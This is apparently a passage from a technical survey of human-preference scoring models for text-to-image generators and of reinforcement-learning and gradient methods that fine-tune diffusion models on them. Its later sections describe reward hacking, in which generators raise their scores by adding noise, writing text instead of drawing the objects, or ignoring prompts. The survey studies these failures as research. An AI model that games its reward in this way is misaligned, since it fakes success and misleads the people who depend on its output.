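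*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, the successor to a smaller scorer called HPS. The researchers employed 50 labelers and 7 checkers, none with special training in art. Because the researchers worried that users' prompts were full of style words, they used ChatGPT to rewrite them as plain sentences. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a portfolio site. The researchers then collected pictures from nine generators of very different quality and added ordinary photographs from COCO, a captioned photo collection.

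Labelers ranked the pictures by their "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". A picture that was clearly better looking and less distorted had to rank higher, even if the other followed the prompt more closely. In the guidelines' example of a cat with two horns, a picture with elf ears in place of the horns should rank above one that is blurred and badly formed. Prompt alignment decided the ranking only when the pictures were about equally appealing.

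The dataset, HPDv2, has 798,090 choices. For training, one person ranked each of 107,515 groups of four pictures, which gives six pairs per group. In the test set, ten people ranked each group. Two people agreed on 78.1% of pairs, and one person agreed with the group's average ranking on 85.0%. HPSv2, another fine-tuned CLIP, reached 83.3%. A model can beat a single person in this way because it learns the average of many people's choices rather than one person's quirks. Wu and colleagues also tuned the training settings on the test set, so the 83.3% is slightly inflated, though most of the settings they tried changed the result by well under a point.

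### Breaking the choice into parts

A choice between two images does not record the reason for it. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used separate ratings for aesthetics, detail, prompt alignment and overall quality. On each of these, 170 annotators and 28 inspectors scored both images in a pair from 1 to 5. Aesthetics covered composition, light, colour, tone and atmosphere, while detail covered texture and distortions of faces, hands and objects. Three annotators judged each of the 918,315 pairs, which came from nine generators.

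The resulting scorer, MPS, adds a filter to CLIP. For each kind of judgment, the developers supply a list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics. The model finds the words in the prompt that relate to that list, hides the others, and compares the remaining words with the image. For a prompt about a black alpaca in a pink suit, the aesthetic score uses "pink", and the alignment score uses "pink suit".

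MPS predicted the overall choice in 74.2% of test pairs and the aesthetic choice in 83.9%. LAION's older predictor, which never receives the prompt, reached 82.9% on aesthetics but only 62.9% on the overall choice. Plain CLIP was almost as good as MPS on alignment but also fell to about 64% overall. In this dataset, simple tools could already predict which picture people found more beautiful or closer to the prompt. Predicting how people weigh the two, along with faults such as bad hands, was harder. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much room for improvement was left.

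VisionReward takes the same idea much further. It comes from a team with the same first author as ImageReward. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, replaced the marks with 61 yes-or-no questions about each picture, on matters such as composition, lighting, detail and violence. Trained annotators answered them for 48,000 pictures from the ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 collections, which made 3 million answers. The team then fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions itself. The score is a weighted sum:

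$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The weights come from 44,000 ordinary choices in HPDv2 and ImageReward's data. For each pair, the program subtracts one picture's answers from the other's and fits the weights so that $\sigma(R_A-R_B)$ predicts the choice. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a checklist in place of a network's hidden features. If two pictures differ only in one answer, and that question has a weight of 0.5, the model predicts that 62% of people will choose the picture with the yes.

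This lets a developer see why one picture scored higher. Annotators gave the same answers 89.3% of the time, compared with roughly 65% agreement on ImageReward's choices, but the comparison is a little unfair. Hardly any picture in such a collection is violent, so two people can agree nearly every time on whether a picture contains violence. The questions are new, but their weights still depend on what the earlier datasets' raters had learned to value.

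### HPSv3 and a wider range of pictures

Most early scorers were trained almost entirely on Stable Diffusion's pictures, with no examples of much better ones, so their scores for newer generators are extrapolations. HPSv3 addresses this with HPDv3, a dataset of 1.08 million pictures and 1.17 million human choices between them. The pictures include crude output from old generators, output from 2024 models such as FLUX.1-dev, and 57,759 high-quality photographs. A vision-language model described each photograph, and generators then made competing pictures from that description.

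The HPSv3 team chose the photographs with an aesthetic predictor. They first tried LAION's, but it strongly favored oil paintings, which fits the museum results in the previous section, so they trained a new one on 20,000 rated pictures. They kept the highest-scoring photographs in each category from a pool of about 5 million. The top of HPSv3's quality range therefore reflects which photographs another model scored highly.

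To qualify, raters had to match the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair. Their instructions were to choose the picture they preferred, taking account of detail, artistry and aesthetics, and to "not only consider the text and image correlation". Two worked examples in the supplement describe raters as correctly or incorrectly identifying a synthetic image, which is a different task. The wording is probably careless, but it leaves some doubt about what those raters thought they were doing.

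For training, the team kept only the pairs for which it was more than 95% confident in the raters' verdict. This confidence is evidently not the share of votes, because in one example 8 of 9 raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98. The rule removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ most. The final training set of 1.5 million pairs also includes 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. The model thus learns one score from people who worked under different instructions.

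HPSv3 uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL, in place of CLIP. Its other new feature is that it predicts two numbers for each picture, a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores that these allow:

$$P(A\succ B)=\iint \sigma(r_A-r_B)\,\mathcal N(r_A\mid\mu_A,s_A)\,\mathcal N(r_B\mid\mu_B,s_B)\,dr_A\,dr_B$$

A larger spread moves the prediction toward 50%. If the mean scores of two pictures differ by 2, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred is 88% when both standard deviations are zero, and about 73% when both are 2. The model can therefore treat a surprising vote as noise without changing its mean scores much.

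The larger network improved accuracy far more than the new loss did. On the HPDv3 test, the model scored 76.3% with the ordinary loss and 76.9% with the new one, while a version built on CLIP scored only 63.5%. The new loss helped most on the Pick-a-Pic test, where it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8%.

### The instructions side by side

| Dataset | Who judged | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
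| ImageReward | Annotators from a labelling company | Rank the pictures, usually putting fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app, with their own prompts | Click on the preferred picture, or declare a tie |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | Rank by general and personal appeal, and use the prompt when appeal is similar |
| MPS | A crowd of 198 | Mark aesthetics, detail, alignment and overall quality separately |
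| VisionReward | Trained annotators | Answer 61 yes-or-no questions about each picture |
| HPDv3 | Raters who passed a test set by artists | Choose the preferred picture on several grounds, not only the match with the text |

These are different tasks, although all of the resulting models go by the name of "human preference". Take a prompt that Xu and colleagues found in ImageReward's data, for a monster peering out of a dark cave in a realistic horror style. Someone who types this into Pick-a-Pic presumably wants to be frightened and will choose the more frightening picture. An annotator for ImageReward may have to mark the same picture as harmful because it causes discomfort, and rank a tamer one above it. Both are following their instructions, and a model trained on one set of choices will contradict a model trained on the other. (A later section covers how the wording of instructions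 affects ratings of faces.)

An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some idea of the size of these differences. They trained models with HPSv3's design, each on a single older dataset. The model trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic's test set but only 61.0% of those in ImageReward's. The model trained on ImageReward's data predicted 65.5% on ImageReward's test set and 64.4% on Pick-a-Pic's. The instructions are not the only possible cause, since the images, prompts and raters also differ. Separating these causes would require the same raters to judge the same pairs under two different instructions, and none of these teams did that.

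### Pictures that contain more than the prompt

PickScore and HPSv2 both score an image by the angle between its embedding and the prompt's embedding, so they can penalize details that the prompt doesn't mention. For the prompt "a cat", many users would prefer a picture of a cat in a candlelit library with rain on the windows to a plain picture of a cat. But the library picture may score lower, because its embedding also reflects the library and the rain and so may lie further from the prompt's.

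Ba and colleagues found in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) that scorers built on text alignment penalize images that contain more detail than their prompts. To fix this, they use one score to measure whether an image contains what the prompt mentions, without penalizing additional detail, and a second model to rate detail and beauty from the image alone.

The second model is effectively an aesthetic predictor, so it would reward extra detail even when the prompt asks for an empty white room. HPSv3 processes the prompt and image together, so it doesn't have to reduce their relation to the angle between two vectors. This may make it less likely to reward unrequested detail, but its published tests don't isolate the effect.

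### How well the models predict choices

The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicts correctly, as Ma and colleagues reported in August 2025. The last row comes from the teams that built the datasets.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
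| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 63.1 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 | no comparable figure |

HPSv3 leads on three of the four tests, and its training data includes choices from the sources of all four. The other scorers also tend to do best on data similar to their training data.

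The percentages depend as much on the pairs as on the models. In HPDv2's test, two people agreed 93% of the time when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. They agreed only 65% of the time on pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which is close to the figure for ImageReward's annotators. HPSv2's accuracy also fell, from 99% to 72%. Every scorer, including LAION's predictor, gets a higher accuracy on a test with many pairs in which one image is clearly better.

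Close comparisons are hard to predict, as results on VisionReward's own benchmark, MonetBench, show. Its 500 image pairs all come from Stable Diffusion XL. With ties removed, VisionReward predicted 59.5% of the choices, PickScore 57.6% and MPS 50.7%, which is about chance. With so few pairs, the 2-point difference between VisionReward and PickScore could easily be due to chance. On HPDv2, VisionReward scored 81.7%, slightly below HPSv2 and MPS.

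Small leads are weak evidence that one scorer is better than another, because published figures for the same scorer on the same test can differ by more. Wu and colleagues report 76.8% for LAION's predictor on HPDv2, while Zhang and colleagues report 72.6%. None of these tests includes images from 2026 generators, which are presumably closer to one another in quality than GLIDE and Stable Diffusion were.

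Ranking generators is much easier than predicting single choices, because errors on individual images partly average out. Across 11 generators, HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. LAION's predictor reached 0.76 despite getting only 60% of single pairs right. A scorer can therefore rank generators fairly well and still be poor at predicting which of two images a user would prefer. Training a generator depends on predicting those single choices, because the scorer has to compare images from the same model.

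### Averages, reasons and individual taste

Votes are good evidence of which picture a group of people chose, on average, from those shown. If both pictures in a pair have six-fingered hands, one still wins, and the model learns to score it higher. The scores carry no information about a picture that wasn't shown, even if everyone would have liked it more.

The reasons for a choice are harder to recover because two pictures from different generators usually differ in colour, sharpness, composition and faces all at once. If the generator that draws better hands also uses stronger colours, a model can predict the votes by rewarding strong colours, and its accuracy on similar pairs will still be high. VisionReward's weights are easier to inspect but have the same limitation. They show which answers tend to accompany a win, but when two qualities usually occur together, the votes are not enough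 to determine which one people cared about.

Most of the datasets also make it hard to tell whose taste the model has learned. ImageReward's team rejected annotators who disagreed with the researchers, the MPS team disqualified people who often differed from the majority, and HPDv3's raters had to agree with a panel of artists. Such checks remove careless workers but can also remove careful people with unusual taste, so the high agreement among those who remain is partly a result of the selection. Wu and colleagues were less strict and would hire someone who did badly on the test if that person could explain their choices.

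Each choice in Pick-a-Pic has an anonymous user number. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these numbers to fit a separate reward for each of 631 people, holding back 50 of each person's choices to test whether the reward predicts them. The method needs many choices from each person, so it covers only the users with the most pairs in the training data. It can't fit personal rewards for the contractors behind HPDv2, because that dataset doesn't identify who made each choice.

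## How a score changes what a generator produces

If slightly more people vote for one kind of picture than another, a preference model gives the more popular kind a slightly higher score. Training a generator to raise that score can turn the small lead in votes into a very large lead in the pictures that users get. The size of that lead depends on how strongly the training favors the score over the generator's original behavior, and a short formula describes the trade-off.

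### The objective and its solution

Call the original generator $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the tuned one $p_\theta$. For a prompt $c$, each gives every possible picture $x$ a probability. The developer wants a high average score $r$ from a generator that stays close to the original. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, start from the usual way of writing this:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

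The KL penalty is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned generator's pictures. It is zero when the two generators are identical, and it grows as the tuned one makes more pictures that the original rarely made. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the original.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

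Here $Z(c)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this $p^*$, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$. Training cannot affect the first term, and the second is highest when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

The ideal tuned generator can therefore make exactly the pictures that the original could, but in different proportions. Each extra point of score multiplies a picture's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a picture that the original made once in a million attempts can become the usual result.

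In practice, no program can calculate a diffusion model's probability for a finished picture, because countless denoising paths lead to it. Deng and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to whole paths. This is a conservative substitute, since the penalty on paths is never smaller than the penalty on pictures.

### How a 60 to 40 split becomes 98 to 2

Suppose the original generator makes portraits in two styles, A and B, equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate preference model learns a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. In the ideal tuned generator, the odds of A over B are

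$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=e^{0.405/\beta}=1.5^{1/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With $\beta=1$, the generator's output matches the raters' split, but only because the original generator made both styles equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, about one picture in 59 is in style B, though 40% of raters prefer it. The scorer predicts the votes perfectly, but training still makes the style preferred by a modest majority nearly the only output. With $\beta=0.01$, even a 51 to 49 split gives A 98% of the output.

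The KL penalty does little to prevent this because the penalty for dropping a style is small. A generator that stops producing B, which made up half of its old output, has a divergence of only $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.07 points, while the average score rises by 0.20.

A value of $\beta$ also can't be interpreted without the units of the score, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The percentages in the table are limits that training approaches, but real runs usually stop earlier. Pictures also differ in much more than style in practice.

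### Choosing or searching without retraining

Best-of-n selection can have much the same effect, although it has no $\beta$. If the generator produces both styles equally often and the score depends only on style, the system returns a picture in style B only when all n pictures are in style B. The share of A is therefore $1-0.5^n$, which is 94% for four pictures and 98% for six. The size of A's lead doesn't matter, because the system only checks which score is highest, so a 51 to 49 split gives the same result as a 90 to 10 split. With a real scorer the effect is weaker, since a very good picture in style B can outscore a mediocre one in style A. The method works with any scorer and takes n times as much computing per result.

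The best-known form of noise optimization is ReNO, short for reward-based noise optimization. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who use it in their audit, give its update rule:

$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=\varepsilon_k+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}\Big[K(\varepsilon_k)+\lambda R\big(G_\theta(\varepsilon_k,p),p\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\varepsilon$ measures how much a small increase in each number of the starting noise would raise the total in brackets. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of each change, the term $K$ keeps the noise ordinary, and $\lambda$ weights the score. ReNO is designed for generators that make a picture in one step, so the program traces the score back through the network only once per round.

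Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) note in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that the main drawback of an older search method, which traces the score through every denoising step, is that it has to start again for each prompt and each scorer. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at first, but afterwards the generator is as fast as before. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning with guidance, which uses the scorer's gradient to steer each denoising step. On 50 pictures of a wolf, guidance raised the average score on LAION's predictor from 5.95 to 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture. Their fine-tuned generator averaged 6.63 and took four seconds per picture.

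### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

The simplest way to fine-tune on a score is to generate many pictures, keep the best and train on them in the usual way. This applies aesthetic filtering to the generator's own output. Black and colleagues tried training on the top tenth of the pictures and, separately, on all of them weighted by score. Both versions raised the score less than their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), did.

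DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions, like a game in which the players learn the score only at the end. At each step, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ at random from a bell curve. The network computes the centre $\mu_\theta$ of the curve, and its width $\sigma_t$ is fixed. The probability of a single step is therefore easy to calculate, even though the probability of the finished picture is not:

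$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

The program then estimates how to change the network's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

The advantage $A$ is the finished picture's score minus the running average for its prompt, divided by the running standard deviation. Training moves the centre of each step's curve toward the point the sampler drew if the picture scored above average, and away from it if the picture scored below average.

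All 50 steps receive the same $A$, although some probably contributed little to the result. This makes the estimate noisy, so DDPO needs many pictures. Black and colleagues generated 256 per round and about 50,000 in a run, which took four hours on a cluster of Google's AI chips. They got four updates from each round by correcting for the difference between the current network and the one that made the pictures. To keep each update small, a clipping rule excludes any further gain once a step's probability has changed by 0.01%.

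DDPO works with any scorer, including one that is not a neural network. Black and colleagues, for example, used the size of the picture's JPEG file as one of their scorers.

DPOK, which another team developed at the same time, uses the same kind of gradient. It adds the KL penalty and a function that learns to predict the expected score, and its developers mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues trained a single model on four of DPOK's prompts, without the penalty, and got higher scores than DPOK's paper reports. But they used their own training settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

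The two methods began with at most a few hundred prompts, and researchers disagree about how well they scale. Deng and colleagues found that DDPO failed when trained on more than 100,000 prompts. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained a close relative of DDPO on 1.5 million prompts at Pinterest, using 128 graphics processors for 12 hours. They added the original denoising loss to the training. They also compared each picture's score with the batch average, because keeping a running average for each of 1.5 million prompts is impractical. But preference models learn only from comparisons within a prompt, so a good picture for a prompt that tends to score low can fall below the batch average, and training then makes that picture less likely.

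### Sending the gradient back through the generator

DDPO uses only the scorer's output, but most scorers are neural networks, and a program can calculate how every pixel affects their score. It can then continue backwards through the denoising steps and work out how every weight in the generator affects the score:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_t}\cdot\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

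$K$ is the number of steps the calculation goes back from the finished picture. The main methods differ in how they choose $K$.

ReFL, from the team behind ImageReward, denoises normally until it reaches a randomly chosen late step. It then jumps to an estimate of the finished picture in one go:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

The formula subtracts the noise that the network predicts, $\epsilon_\theta$, and rescales the result; $\sigma_t$ and $\alpha_t$ are the known proportions of noise and picture at step $t$. The scorer rates the estimate, and the gradient passes back through that one prediction. The estimate has to be made at a late step because early estimates are blurry.

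DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, finishes the image and then sends the gradient back through all the denoising steps or only the last $K$. A variant called DRaFT-LV sends it back through only the last step, but also makes extra copies by adding a little noise to the finished image and denoising it again, and includes their gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast for around 10% more computation.

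AlignProp picks $K$, the number of denoising steps it backpropagates through, at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced this random choice in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* after finding that backpropagating through all the steps every time ruined the generator within two passes over the prompts.

Memory is the main obstacle, because the calculation needs the network's intermediate results from every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 1 terabyte. They halved this by training only small add-on matrices, with about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million. They then recomputed most of the intermediate results when needed instead of storing them, which reduced the memory to 15 gigabytes, small enough for one graphics processor. *Reward Score Matching*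 (2026), which puts many of these methods into one framework, describes DRaFT's short version as giving up accuracy to save memory, since the steps before the last $K$ get no direct signal from the score.

The short version did not perform worse in Clark and colleagues' tests. Gradients grew out of control as they passed through more steps, and going back one step gave the best score for the computing used. This still changed the whole image, because the same network performs every step. But when Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on HPSv2, going back one step gave a lower average score (2.91) than going back ten steps (3.14) or a random number of steps (3.30). The two teams' training settings differed in many ways, so the best number of steps, $K$, may depend on those settings.

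The DRaFT and AlignProp teams both found that their methods raise the score much faster than DDPO. DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast on LAION's predictor. AlignProp reached an average HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same machines, though the untuned generator already scored 2.74. The advantage was much smaller at Pinterest's scale, where DRaFT took 8.4 hours to level off and Zhang and colleagues' version of policy gradients took 12.1.

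### Why gradients find a scorer's errors fastest

The speed comes from the amount of information in a gradient. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change each one. DDPO uses a single number for the whole picture, so it finds helpful changes by trial and error. The gradient carries just as much information about the scorer's mistakes. If a faint texture raises the score for no good reason, the gradient gives the changes that add it, whereas DDPO can reinforce the texture only after it has appeared by chance in some of its pictures.

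Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately. They replaced the scorer with a network that recognizes objects. Using the same calculation as with a scorer that predicts beauty, they tuned the generator until the network classified its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals gained cat-like textures but kept their shapes, so a person would still recognize them as bears, dogs and mice. The network evidently relied more on texture than on shape.

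LAION's predictor is especially easy to exploit. Its score depends only on the angle between a picture's embedding and one fixed direction, so the score keeps rising until the embedding points in that direction. On pictures of animals, Prabhudesai and colleagues raised the average score from 5.73 to 8.94, while DDPO reached 7.18. An average of 8.94 is higher than the ratings of almost all the contest photographs the predictor was trained on, so it is little evidence of whether people would like the pictures.

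DDPO also reaches this region and exploits scorers' errors, as the next section describes, but it does so without using scorers' gradients and takes longer. It is less clear whether using gradients does more harm for each point of score gained. A fair test would stop every method at the same score and ask people to compare the pictures.

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking partly to optimizing the late denoising steps. ReFL and DRaFT usually send gradients only through these steps, when the generator settles colour and fine texture. The easiest way to raise the score there is to add a colour cast or smoother surface that the scorer happens to favour. This explanation is plausible, but training through the early steps can also cause problems, since AlignProp's generator failed when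 the gradient went back through every step.

### Learning directly from pairs

Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace, Meihua Dang and colleagues presented in 2024, does without a separate scorer. It adapts direct preference optimization, a method for language models, and it starts from the solution of the KL objective. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

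The term with $Z(c)$ is impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every picture with the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. The probability that people prefer the winner $w$ to the loser $l$ becomes

$$P(w\succ l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p^*(w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p^*(l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l\mid c)}\Big)$$

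Training adjusts the generator until this formula fits the recorded choices. A diffusion model's probabilities are impractical to compute, so the program uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both pictures and measures how badly the tuned network and the original predict that noise. The loss falls when the tuned network does better than the original on the preferred picture and worse on the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, it can also fall when the network gets worse on both pictures, as long as it worsens more on the rejected one.

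This saves computation because the program needs neither a scorer nor new pictures during training. But it does not protect minority tastes, because its ideal solution is the same as before. With enough votes split 60 to 40 and $\beta=0.1$, style A again makes up 98% of the output.

The fixed set of pairs is also a limitation, because as the generator changes, its pictures look less and less like those that people compared. Deng and colleagues' own method, PRDP, generates new pairs during training and again uses a scorer. It trains the generator so that the difference between the two log-ratios in the formula equals the difference between the pictures' scores, divided by $\beta$. Training was stable on more than 100,000 prompts.

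### Group-relative training for flow models

Many newer generators use flow matching, and their usual sampler makes no random choices after the starting noise. DDPO's gradient needs random steps, because it works by making some draws more likely and others less so. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding randomness to each step:

$$z_{t-\Delta}=z_t+\Delta\,u_\theta-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\xi$$

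The first two terms are the ordinary step of length $\Delta$ along the predicted direction $u_\theta$ from noise to picture. The third removes a little more of the estimated old noise $\hat\epsilon$, and the last adds fresh noise $\xi$. With small steps, the last two terms balance, so the sampler produces the same range of pictures as it would without them. Too little fresh noise slows learning because the pictures hardly differ, while too much degrades them.

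The rest of the method comes from GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which developers first used for language models. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, 24 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the program compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{24})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{24})}$$

The program needs no running average and never compares scores across prompts. It clips the update as in DDPO, and the KL penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the tuned and original networks predict.

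In the two-style example, dividing by the standard deviation keeps the direction of the raters' preference but removes its size. Suppose 12 of the 24 pictures are in style A, 12 are in style B, and the score depends only on style. Every A picture then has an advantage of +1 and every B picture has −1, whether raters split 51 to 49 or 90 to 10. The push against each remaining B picture also gets stronger as training makes style B rarer. When only one picture in the group is in style B, its advantage is −4.8. In real groups, other differences between the pictures increase the standard deviation and weaken the effect.

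Liu and colleagues made training more than four times as fast by using 10 denoising steps in training and the full 40 afterwards. The training pictures are blurry and slightly off in colour, but the program only has to rank them. With groups of the same size, the method also raised scores more than either training on each group's best picture or using direct preference optimization on its best and worst.

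DanceGRPO, also from 2025, adds randomness to flow models in the same way. Shen and colleagues found that it took 480 hours of graphics-processor time on FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, compared with 16 for ReFL and 24 for DRaFT-LV.

### Which methods are in use in 2026

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing; it picks a picture | Any scorer | n pictures per result |
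| ReNO | The starting noise | A scorer with a gradient | A new search for each picture |
| DDPO, DPOK | The generator | Any scorer | Tens of thousands of scored pictures |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | The generator | A scorer with a gradient | Memory |
| Diffusion-DPO | The generator | Pairs with a known winner | Collecting the pairs |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | The generator | Any scorer | A group of pictures for every prompt |

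Group-relative training is a very active research area in 2026, even though it takes a lot of compute. *Mage-Flow*, for example, trains its generator this way. Its text-recognition check can serve as a scorer unchanged, because group-relative methods need only a number from the scorer, while ReFL and DRaFT need a gradient.

Much of the new research tries to fix details of the method. Flow-GRPO, like DDPO, gives every denoising step the same advantage. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) aim to credit each step separately, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) adapts the training to what the generator can already do. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the added randomness.

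The older methods are still used or studied. Abdel Magid and colleagues list best-of-n and noise optimization among the current uses of reward models, and *Reward Score Matching* analyses DRaFT. DDPO's main influence has been its treatment of denoising as a series of decisions, which Flow-GRPO also uses.

### When the scorer ignores the prompt

With an aesthetic predictor, the score $r(x,c)$ in the solution of the KL objective becomes $r(x)$, and the prompt affects the result only through the original generator:

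$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose a user asks for a rusty car, and the original generator returns a lovely beach once in a million attempts. The beach scores 2 points higher than the car. With $\beta=1$, the beach becomes about seven times as likely, which is still too rare to notice. With $\beta=0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and more than 99% of the pictures are beaches. As $\beta$ falls, the prompt loses its effect quite suddenly, once the gain in score outweighs the rarity of the picture.

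Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't depend on the prompt. The same direction raises the score from LAION's predictor for rusty cars, wolves and wedding cakes, so the best policy is to make the same picture for every prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose formula also scores the picture alone, found that their generator did this when they sent gradients back through all the denoising steps.

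Preference models make a generator less likely to ignore the prompt, because they give a picture of a beach a lower score when the prompt asks for a car. Clark and colleagues trained a generator mainly on PickScore and HPSv2, with a small contribution from LAION's predictor. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", it almost always produced what the prompt described, while the original generator did so less than half the time. But a general preference for detail can outweigh the prompt's effect on the score. The same trained generator sometimes made richly detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple style.

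## Training experiments in which the score rises and the images get worse

Reward hacking appeared in the first experiments that fine-tuned diffusion models with reinforcement learning, and researchers have since found it with newer generators and scorers. Only some of these researchers asked people to compare the images, while others relied on a second scorer or looked at examples themselves. In one widely repeated case, the tuned generator still beat the original on every published measure.

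### Early cases

The clearest failures in the DDPO paper by Black and colleagues came from rewards other than aesthetic scores. When the reward increased with JPEG file size, the generator first added sharp edges and fine noise to its pictures of animals, and eventually produced nothing but noise, which JPEG compresses badly. In another run, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched a prompt such as "six turtles". The generator began to write the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and one result has eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

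The run on LAION's predictor is harder to judge. It turned realistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork, so the generator may have learned the raters' taste quite accurately, but someone who types "wolf" may well want a photograph. The effect appeared on prompts outside the training set too, strongly for other animals and less so for objects such as toasters. How far the score rose is uncertain because the original code for this reward had a bug. Clark and colleagues used figures from DDPO's developers instead of the published curve.

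Black and colleagues also trained on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked LAION's score as a check. For "four wolves in the park", LAION's score dropped before the generator had made 25,000 pictures. They considered the problem mild, but they took their example pictures from the last version of each generator before its output deteriorated, which they picked by hand. The examples therefore don't show how bad the deterioration got.

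Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest trained Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward as the reward, using five methods and running each until its score levelled off or the training failed. Raters then compared images from the team's own method with those from each alternative on 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. The scores below are averages for prompts from DiffusionDB.

| Method | ImageReward | LAION's predictor | Rank with raters |
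|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
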